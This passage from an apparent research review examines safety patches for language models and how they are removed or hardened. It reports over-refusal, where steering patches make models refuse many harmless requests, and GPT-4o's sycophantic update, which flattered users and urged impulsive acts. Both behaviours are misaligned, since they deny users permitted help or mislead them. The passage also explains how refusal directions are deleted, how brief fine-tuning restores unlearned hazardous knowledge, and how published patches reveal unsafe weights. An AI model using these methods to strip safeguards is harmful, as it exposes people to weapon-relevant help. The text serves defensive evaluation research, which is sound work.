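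The patches were four kinds of steering, so the results don't carry over directly to adapters. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every input. CAST applies the same push only when the model's internal state resembles the state a harmful request produces. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the push to each prompt. The table gives averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

| Patch | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) |
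|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 |

AST was best at blocking harmful requests, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. The more selective patches refused far fewer harmless requests, though all of them caused some new refusals.

Canesse and colleagues also gave the patched models a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With CAST, an 8-billion-weight Llama model lost only 0.07 percentage points on this test, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. A small Gemma model from Google lost 0.52 points on the knowledge test and 22.0 on harmless neighbours. A developer who checked only general ability would have concluded that these patches had no side effects. AdaSteer had the opposite effect on a Mistral model, which lost only 3.2 points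 on harmless neighbours but nearly 12 on the knowledge test, so neither test can replace the other.

The harmless neighbours also help explain what a patch reacts to. With AlphaSteer, the Llama model mostly answered harmless questions that contained alarming words, but refused many that had the same form as the harmful one. With CAST, the Gemma model had more trouble with the alarming words. These results suggest which harmless examples are needed to correct each patch.

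The scoring here is more reliable than in Han and Takahashi's study, probably because it only has to detect refusals. The automated scorer agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 answers. Its errors were more often missed refusals than false detections, so the real over-refusal rate may be slightly higher than the table shows.

On Llama-4-Scout, a larger model with 109 billion weights, AST answered 94.5% of harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, which nearly reverses their order on the small models. AST also blocked fewer harmful requests than AlphaSteer. A company that chose its patch from the small-model results would therefore have to test it again on the large model.

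### Withdrawing a bad update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This is a well-documented example of a developer rolling back a change to a model's behaviour, although the change was an ordinary product update rather than a safety patch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

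The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

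This also complicates auditing, because testing W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂ does not reveal what W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ will do, as Arif and colleagues also found with stacked prefixes. An auditor who wants to separate the effects of two changes needs four runs: neither, each alone, and both. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs. In practice a developer will test the changes one by one and then all of them together, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

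The complete package also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. An audit covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and these testers had no score to support their impression.

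OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend it monitored how people used the model, including their feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late on Sunday the company reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, a written instruction that the model receives at the start of every conversation. On Monday it started returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

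OpenAI went back to an earlier version of the whole model instead of subtracting the faulty part of the update, which presumably meant giving up the useful changes too. This was reasonable, because the company thought several changes had contributed to the problem and was still working out how. If the changes had been stored separately, it might have kept some of them. But it would have had to test the remaining combination first, whereas going back to a version that had already been in use was quicker.

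OpenAI could act this quickly because it controlled the servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with OpenAI's later release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed in the same way.

Rollback also did nothing for the conversations that had already taken place. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic interactions can cause distress and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The model's return to normal on Tuesday would not have helped someone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine with its encouragement. Fast rollback limits how many people a fault reaches, so it helps most when the fault does its damage gradually. If a model gives one person usable instructions for a weapon, even a rollback within a day may come too late.

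### Correcting a patch

Sometimes the owner wants to keep what a patch does and fix only its side effects. Han and Takahashi tried this with Vikhr, one of the models their patch had made worse. They suspected that the problem came from the harmless prompts they had used to find the direction v. Many of those prompts came from the tests for over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting their average probably pushed the patch away from good behaviour on those tests. They recalculated v with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts and changed nothing else.

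With the new patch, Vikhr's over-refusal score went from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2, and the mean of its four scores went from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.5. A Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data improved as well, from a gain of 0.2 to a gain of 2.8, although its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. The operator swaps one small file for another, without retraining or changing the underlying model. Han and Takahashi tested the new direction only on these two models, which they chose because the first patch had worked badly on them, so the new patch might be worse than the first for some of the other models.

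If the first patch had been fused into Vikhr's weights with no record, the operator would have had to find an older copy of the model or work out the change from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, the study of factual edits mentioned earlier, gives an idea of how well the second option can work. Each edit in its main tests adds a rank-1 matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. In one example, the edit made GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow. The researchers first tried to trace edits, which means working out the inserted answer from the edited weights alone. They made 600 practice edits with known answers and trained other parts of the model to produce the inserted answer from the edited matrix. On new edits, the method found the right answer up to 99% of the time, and at least 88% of the time for every model and both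 editing methods in the main tests. It recovers only the inserted answer, so an investigator would learn that someone had put in "Glasgow" but would not yet know that the edit was about the Greek army.

To reverse an edit, they relied on the fact that it has to be strong enough to override what the model already knows. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

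W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where W′ is the edited matrix, the u's and v's are directions of length 1, and each σ gives the strength of its piece. The edit turned out to sit mostly in the first few pieces. Deleting these restored the model's original next word for up to 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In the first example, the model went back to saying Athens.

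Removing the inserted answer was easier than recovering the original. After the reversal, Llama 3 still gave the inserted answer in about 6% of cases, but it gave the original in only 80%. In the remaining cases, roughly one in seven, it gave a third answer. For example, one edit had changed the model's answer about a Canadian singer's citizenship to Belgian, and after the reversal the model answered American.

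The strongest pieces of a matrix also contain information unrelated to the edit, so deleting them changes the model in other ways. The researchers compared the original and repaired models' probabilities for the next word, using a measure that is zero when the two are identical. For Llama 3 the difference fell from about 10 after the edit to 0.6 after the reversal, and for Qwen2.5 from about 9 to 1.5. Llama 3 did as well on six standard language tests after the reversal as before it, so the damage to general ability seems small. Detaching an adapter that was never merged would reduce the difference to exactly zero for every model and every prompt, and nobody would need to know what the adapter did.

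A model may also contain several edits when its owner wants to undo only one. Deleting the strongest pieces tends to remove all the edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reverse only chosen edits. It starts from a list of facts that someone has already identified as edited and wants to reverse. It then learns which entries in the strongest pieces matter for those facts, and shrinks only those entries. In one test on GPT2-XL, deleting the pieces preserved only 21% of the answers that should have stayed edited, while the selective method preserved 74%.

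That is a large improvement, but the method still lost about a quarter of the edits the owner wanted to keep. Jiang and colleagues also expect it to work only for a moderate number of edits, since a larger number can become hard to tell apart. These methods are most useful to someone who has received a model with unknown changes from a stranger. An owner who made the changes could have stored each one separately, and could then subtract the bad one without searching for it.

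## Why model safeguards are easy to remove

An owner who undoes a patch usually wants the earlier model back with nothing else changed. An outsider who wants harmful answers has an easier task, because they can tolerate some damage elsewhere as long as the model answers harmful requests well. Such an attacker can remove most safeguards on open-weight models with very few resources, largely because safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place.

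### Knowledge and willingness

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects separately from its compliance with dangerous requests. To test knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but they serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The researchers counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would have refused to reply got a score. To test compliance, they generated 1,111 openly dangerous questions and had an AI judge decide whether each reply complied.

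They then removed the safeguards from models in two families, some by brief fine-tuning and some by editing the weights directly. In Meta's Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed these figures, but it raised compliance with the dangerous biology questions from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

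Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance as a rough measure of danger. If compliance goes from 5% to 95%, the product rises by about 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and by about 0.77 for a model with 85%. By this measure, removing safeguards therefore increases the danger most for the largest models, although they look about as safe as the small ones with safeguards in place. One weakness of the measure, which they acknowledge, is that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is also much easier than writing instructions that work.

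An attacker can also remove the safeguards without making the model much less useful. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and by less in the larger models. Editing the weights directly left the answers about as good as before.

### Where refusal sits

By 2023 researchers knew that very little training could undo a model's refusal of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5, a hosted OpenAI model, to answer such requests by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal.

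*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into a model's original training, collects several explanations. One is that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and a little more training can change them back. Those tokens affect the rest of the reply because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with a heading tends to continue as an answer.

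Another explanation is that developers use far less text for safety training than for training the original model. Ji and colleagues (2025) argued mathematically that fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. On this account, fine-tuning a model for any purpose tends to move it back towards how it behaved before safety training.

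In 2024 two groups located refusal more precisely. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average internal states that harmful and harmless instructions produce in chat models. The difference is a single direction, like the one in Han and Takahashi's patch. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but deleting the direction from their internal states effectively disabled refusal. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. An attacker can make the deletion permanent by editing the weights. Han and Takahashi cite attack success rates of up to about 80% for this kind of edit on Alibaba's Qwen chat models.

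The other group, Wei and colleagues, looked for the weights that matter for safety but not for general usefulness. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that these made up about 3% of the total. "Abliteration" is the informal name for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights, without fine-tuning.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model that someone has tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including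 safety refusals and replies that the request is too vague, and found that each had its own direction. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and deleting a direction left some components of refusal in place.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety occupies a separate region of the weights. In its experiments, the parts of the weights that most affected harmful behaviour also affected useful behaviour, so a developer probably can't protect refusal by guarding one small region. The edited models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested lost almost no quality, although this overlap suggests that removing refusal should damage the rest of the model. Refusal may involve many directions, only some of which an attacker needs to find.

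### Unlearning and its reversal

If safety training fails because it leaves dangerous knowledge in place, a developer could try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model. To test how well unlearning holds up, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or internal states.

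They rated each unlearned model by how selectively it had lost the knowledge:

unlearning score = (drop in biology score − drop in general ability) ÷ largest possible drop in biology score

The original model scored 0.70 on the biology part of WMDP, and guessing would score 0.25, so the largest possible drop is 0.45. Representation rerouting lowered the biology score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01. Subtracting the second drop from the first and dividing by 0.45 gives 0.96. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) lowered the biology score by 0.42 but also lowered general ability by 0.38, so the same calculation gives 0.09.

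The table shows the best checkpoint for each method. The middle three columns are percentages of biology questions answered correctly.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
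| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Before tampering, models treated with several of these methods did little better than guessing on the hazardous questions and kept nearly all their general ability. Fine-tuning then restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on those questions for every method that had preserved general ability. This took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues allow an attacker thousands of steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points.

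Most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned models, and the fine-tuning made it accessible again. Some of these attacks trained the models on biology papers, which might have taught them something new. But the same kinds of tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, from 70% to 71% (first row of the table). If the attacks worked mainly by teaching biology, the original model should have gained more.

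TAR was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning. However, its models often struggled to write fluent text, so Che and colleagues consider the models' resistance unremarkable.

The prompt attacks recovered much less, between 1 and 14 points. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Unlearning may therefore be a reasonable safeguard for a hosted model whose users can only send it text, but it gives very little protection once users have the weights.

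Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine published versions of the same model. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and tampering overcame that training in all eight. Every model in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers might have since found ways to make refusal more durable. The developer of one removal method claimed that the usual direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. He edited each model's weights by several methods, gave each edited model 972 harmful prompts, and had an AI judge count the remaining refusals.

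Safeguards were harder to remove from the newer model than from the older one in some cases but not others. After edits based on a refusal direction, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After a method that doesn't rely on a direction, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above.

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused almost equally often, 83% and 84% of the time. After the direction-based edits, the newer model refused more often than the older one, by 37 points on average. But the other method cut the newer model's refusal rate to 11%, slightly below its predecessor's. The difference between edits was even larger for the newer Gemma model, where one had no useful effect, leaving refusal at about 90%, and another reduced it to under 1%. A developer who had tried only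 the first edit might have concluded that the model was tamper-resistant.

Some of the differences between generations are probably noise. Young edited most models only once per method. When he repeated every edit on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, refusal changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. Only the OLMo increase exceeded both of his estimates of the noise.

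His figures also understate what a determined person can do. He tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused fewer prompts than his own best version of the same model. For the newest Qwen model, the public version refused 1.4% of the prompts and his best version 14%. A typical search for an edit took only 18 minutes with the direction-based methods and 81 minutes with the other method, on a single high-end processor. Across 42 edited models, average scores on five tests of general ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

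Removing refusal does not make a model more skilled. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In Young's main experiment, a second classifier rated about three-quarters of the non-refusals as harmful. The danger of a model whose refusal has been removed therefore depends mostly on what it could already do, which fits the finding that the safety gap grows with model size.

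### Separate, merged and trained-in safeguards

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can strip an easily removable patch as easily as the owner can. But choosing a patch that nobody can cleanly remove isn't necessarily safer. Nobody can subtract unlearning from a model without the original weights or a record of the change, yet a few steps of fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge.

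An outsider can choose the cheapest way around a safeguard, so the cost to them is

cost = min(detach the patch, tamper with the model, get an unpatched copy)

Making a patch detachable reduces the first of these to almost nothing. The added risk depends on how large the other two are.

A patch can come as a separate file, which is how developers commonly release low-rank adapters, according to *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026). A developer who ships such a patch alongside the model also publishes the unpatched model. If the unpatched weights W were already public, as with the models that Han and Takahashi patched, making the patch detachable adds essentially no risk from people who want the unpatched model.

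Shipping the patch separately adds risk if the developer has never released the original weights, W, because it gives outsiders a model they could otherwise only approximate by tampering. It saves them perhaps an hour of computing and some skill, and the model they get performs better. Tampering brought the RMU model back to 57% on the biology questions, whereas the original weights would have scored 70%. For safeguards this weak, the increase in risk is real but modest.

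If the developer merges the same patch into the weights, the result has exactly the same shape as the original model, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) explains, so there is no file to leave out. An outsider can still download W if it is public. If it isn't, they can tamper with the merged model, and there is no obvious reason why merging would make refusal harder to remove. If the developer has published several merged versions, an outsider may also be able to calculate W from them, an attack that *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* considers.

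Developers usually combine ordinary safety training with training that makes the model useful, so going back to the earlier weights loses both. Meta publishes its Llama-3.2-1B model as it was before this training. In Han and Takahashi's tests, that version scored 17.5 points lower than the finished model on safety but also 13.5 points lower on general ability. An outsider who wants a capable model without safeguards is therefore better off removing them from the finished one. Removing a separate safety patch avoids this loss of ability because everything useful is already in W. But the prospect of losing ability gives defenders little protection while outsiders can remove refusal from the finished model in minutes and keep its usefulness.

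Someone who wants a model without safeguards may not have to remove them personally. Other people had already removed refusal from nine of the ten base models in Young's study and published the modified versions. Anyone who can find and run one of these versions only has to download it, regardless of how the original developer built the safeguard.

Merging does help with people who aren't trying to defeat the patch, because a merged patch works by default. An operator may forget to load a separate file or may use software that doesn't support it. Someone annoyed by over-refusal may switch off an adapter but not look for a model with the patch removed.

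An outsider can't reach the patch in any of these forms on a hosted model, so making it detachable adds almost no risk. If customers can fine-tune the model, a separate patch can even help, because the provider can apply it after the customer's training, as in the TRACE method.

For open-weight models, the argument against detachable patches is strongest when the safeguards are much more durable than the ones in these studies. If a developer shipped a safeguard that could resist weeks of fine-tuning as a removable file, deleting the file would be by far the easiest attack, and nearly all the protection would be wasted.

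### What a published patch reveals

An attacker can also learn from a patch what to weaken. Han and Takahashi's patch enlarges the part of a matrix's output that lies along the safety direction, and reversing the patch's sign shrinks that part instead. They warn that someone could use a leaked or stolen adapter in this way to reduce refusal, or could combine patches without authorisation. They say nothing can make such edits cryptographically impossible on an open-weight model. They therefore want developers to treat these files as controlled items, and they favour staged disclosure, in which they would release their own adapters only with a misuse review.

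The warning is reasonable, since their patch and the attacks on refusal use closely related directions. But withholding the file probably won't slow an attacker much, because finding the direction takes very little computing and the researchers plan to publish the code that does it. Withholding the adapters also affects the organisations the patch is meant for. For a patch like this, staged disclosure mostly keeps a ready-made file from people who couldn't produce one themselves.

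A vector of weight differences (Δ) can reveal more, because the provider makes it by subtracting the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy of its model from the original weights. Anyone who has the original and Δ can recover the unsafe copy by calculating W_original − Δ, so publishing the patch for an open-weight model also publishes the unsafe copy. Merging the patch into the model doesn't necessarily hide it either. If both the patched and unpatched models are public, anyone can subtract one from the other to recover Δ, apart from rounding error.

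Secrecy is more valuable when a patch repairs a fault that few people know about. An attacker could then find the fault by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, and it would still be present in every copy that hasn't been updated.

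## Training safeguards to resist removal, and the cost to later correction

A few steps of fine-tuning can undo most safeguards, partly because ordinary safety training isn't designed to withstand further training. Several research groups have tried to choose Δ so that further training doesn't bring the harmful behaviour back. But an owner may also have to train the model further to correct a faulty patch, and a patch that resists an attacker's training may resist the owner's too.

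### Simulating attacks during training

TAR, the method that best withstood fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' tests, makes simulated attacks part of the training. Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which doesn't have to resist tampering yet. They then repeat these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on the kind of data an attacker might use.
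2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would make the attacked copy safer, averaging over several attacks.
4. Calculate which change would keep the original model good at ordinary text.
5. Apply a weighted sum of the two changes to the original model and discard the copies.

If θ stands for the patched model's current weights, W + Δ, the training looks for the θ that minimises

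λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_unsafe(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

L_unsafe is high if the model is unsafe after an attack. L_useful is high if the model predicts harmless text badly, or if its internal states on that text differ from what they were before step 1 first ran. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L_unsafe and L_useful, and were 4 and 1 in the main experiments.

Step 3 is the difficult one because an exact calculation would have to trace how a small change in θ alters each of the 64 attack steps. TAR avoids this by writing attack(θ) as θ + a, where a is the total change the attack made, and treating a as fixed. TAR then treats any change that would improve the attacked copy as an improvement to θ as well.

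The choice of L_unsafe also mattered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the attacked copy to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens. With enough training, this held up through the whole simulated attack. When they instead trained models to make the attacker's own training loss as large as possible, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again.

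They tested the finished models, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns are averages over the attacks.

| Hazardous subject | General knowledge, before and with TAR | Hazardous knowledge, before and with TAR | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks |
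|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 → 54.9 | 70.5 → 24.0 | 31.3 | 57.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 → 57.9 | 47.8 → 29.2 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| Computer security | 68.2 → 55.8 | 46.4 → 26.3 | 29.5 | 39.4 |

On these averages, TAR is far more durable than the other methods, and Tamirisa and colleagues claim in their abstract that it resists thousands of fine-tuning steps. They describe the loss in capability as modest, but TAR lowers general knowledge scores by 10 to 12 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered 64% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR failed against the two attacks that trained an adapter instead of the full weights, but they expected future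 work to fix this easily.

### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that defences like TAR only make attacks require more effort, because a strong enough attack can still train the model on harmful data. Their method, SEAM, is designed to leave a successful attacker with a broken model.

SEAM works on gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights a small distance against it. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples, g_u the gradient on useful ones, and η the size of the step. One step of harmful training changes the loss on useful examples by about

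−η (g_h · g_u)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive, so harmful training also makes the model slightly better at useful tasks. If they point in opposite directions, harmful training makes it worse. SEAM therefore trains the model to push the two gradients apart, with the loss

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_u)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it sets the trap by pushing them in opposite directions. A short attack might finish before the trap does much damage, so L_unlearn makes the harmful answers less likely to begin with, forcing the attacker to take more steps. L_refuse teaches the model to refuse the same harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o.

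Training on the cosine term takes a lot of computation because the term already contains gradients. Minimising it directly would require knowing how each entry of a gradient changes with each weight, which for 7 billion weights means about 49 billion billion numbers. Wang and colleagues instead move the weights a tiny distance in a chosen direction, calculate the gradient again, and divide the change in the gradient by the distance. They prove that the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the distance, although too small a distance causes numerical problems.

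SEAM was trained on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples and tested on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The SEAM paper reports that the models remained useful and able to learn harmless tasks, stayed safe under weak attacks, and collapsed under strong ones.

### Sealing off a capability in advance

Gradient sealing has the slightly different aim of stopping people from teaching a model something it may never have known, such as private information about particular people (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*). The developer has a sample of the forbidden material but doesn't know what data an attacker will use.

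The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy on the sample and records which internal units receive higher inputs as a result. An attacker's training would probably use the same units. The developer then goes back to the original weights and trains the model to make the inputs to those units strongly negative on forbidden material. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary ones.

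Negative inputs help because of the function φ that each unit applies to its input u. The training signal for the weights that feed the unit is

c × φ′(u) × h

where h is the vector coming into the unit, c depends on the rest of the model, and φ′(u) is the slope of φ. In the Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.0004 when u is −10. A unit with an input of −10 therefore passes on almost no signal, and the weights feeding it barely change.

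Li and colleagues tested this on models that had never seen the facts about 20 invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 200 questions and answers about these authors. The table gives the highest score for reproducing the forbidden answers, from 0 to 100, among saved versions that kept at least 90% of the model's usefulness.

| Model | No defence | Sealed with different data from the attacker's | Sealed with the same data |
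|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1 | 27.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 | 86.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1 | 59.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.1 |

A real developer won't have the attacker's data, so the third column matters most, and its results are inconsistent. Sealing made no difference to the largest Qwen model, and the 8-billion-weight Llama model reproduced more forbidden material with the defence than without it. Sealing had a dramatic effect on Llama-3.2-3B, but it seems to have worked more like SEAM, by damaging the attacker's model. Halfway through the attack, the sealed model reproduced about as much forbidden material as the undefended one (19.9 against 19.4), but by then it had lost too much usefulness for that output to count.

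Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing stops a model from relearning hazardous biology. After a 125-step attack, the sealed model scored 34% and the undefended one scored 65%. The older unlearning method RMU did almost as well as sealing, at 35%. But Che and colleagues had brought an RMU model back to 57%, which suggests that Li and colleagues' attack was fairly mild, although the two studies used different base models.

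### How tests of durability mislead

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, and small choices can change the result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) show this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by rerunning the published tests of two defences, TAR and representation noising. Representation noising pushes a model's internal states on harmful material towards random noise.

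Fine-tuning normally presents the examples in random order, so the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Qi and colleagues took three attacks from the TAR paper and used the original code to run each one five times on the published biology model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other brought the score back to about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but the best of the five runs reached more than 60% for every attack, compared with about 70% before TAR was applied. The average is a poor measure of the protection because an attacker can keep the best run and discard the others.

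Averaging over different attacks can also hide failures. If 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two bring it back to 70%, the average is 31%, which looks like a success. TAR's published average for biology is close to that, and two of its 28 attacks were the adapter attacks that broke it. Another 18 were variations on one approach with one dataset, so the list was less diverse than its length suggests.

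The score also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. The first published version of the TAR biology model scored about 25% when the test looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. It scored over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full reply, so the knowledge was still in the model before anyone had tampered with it. A second version fixed this, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

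Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those attacks, the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably wrecked the model. An attack that kept those early steps stable recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR seems to work more by making fine-tuning unstable than by removing the knowledge. In line with this, training on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. For models protected by representation noising, training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the harmful answers.

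They compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a listed set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim that a model resists "5,000 steps of fine-tuning" is less informative, because it leaves out most of what an attacker might vary.

### What outside tests found

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues addressed several of these problems by trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and reporting the most harmful result. They ran nine attacks on the 21 models and counted only results within their 10% limit on lost capability. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model's highest score was above 0.74.

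The five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under attack, the undefended model reached 0.88 and the TAR version about 0.76. TAR therefore gave some protection, but its model was much less capable even before the attack, scoring about 0.18 on the test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

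Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' capability scores from around 0.4 to under 0.1, but average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was still at least 0.70.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. A defence called Booster, which looks for weights that respond little to harmful training, reduced harmfulness on one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. This attack resembles a case where a customer accidentally trains on data containing a few harmful examples. Hardening may therefore help against accidents even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

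Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues concluded in their review that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other people test them.

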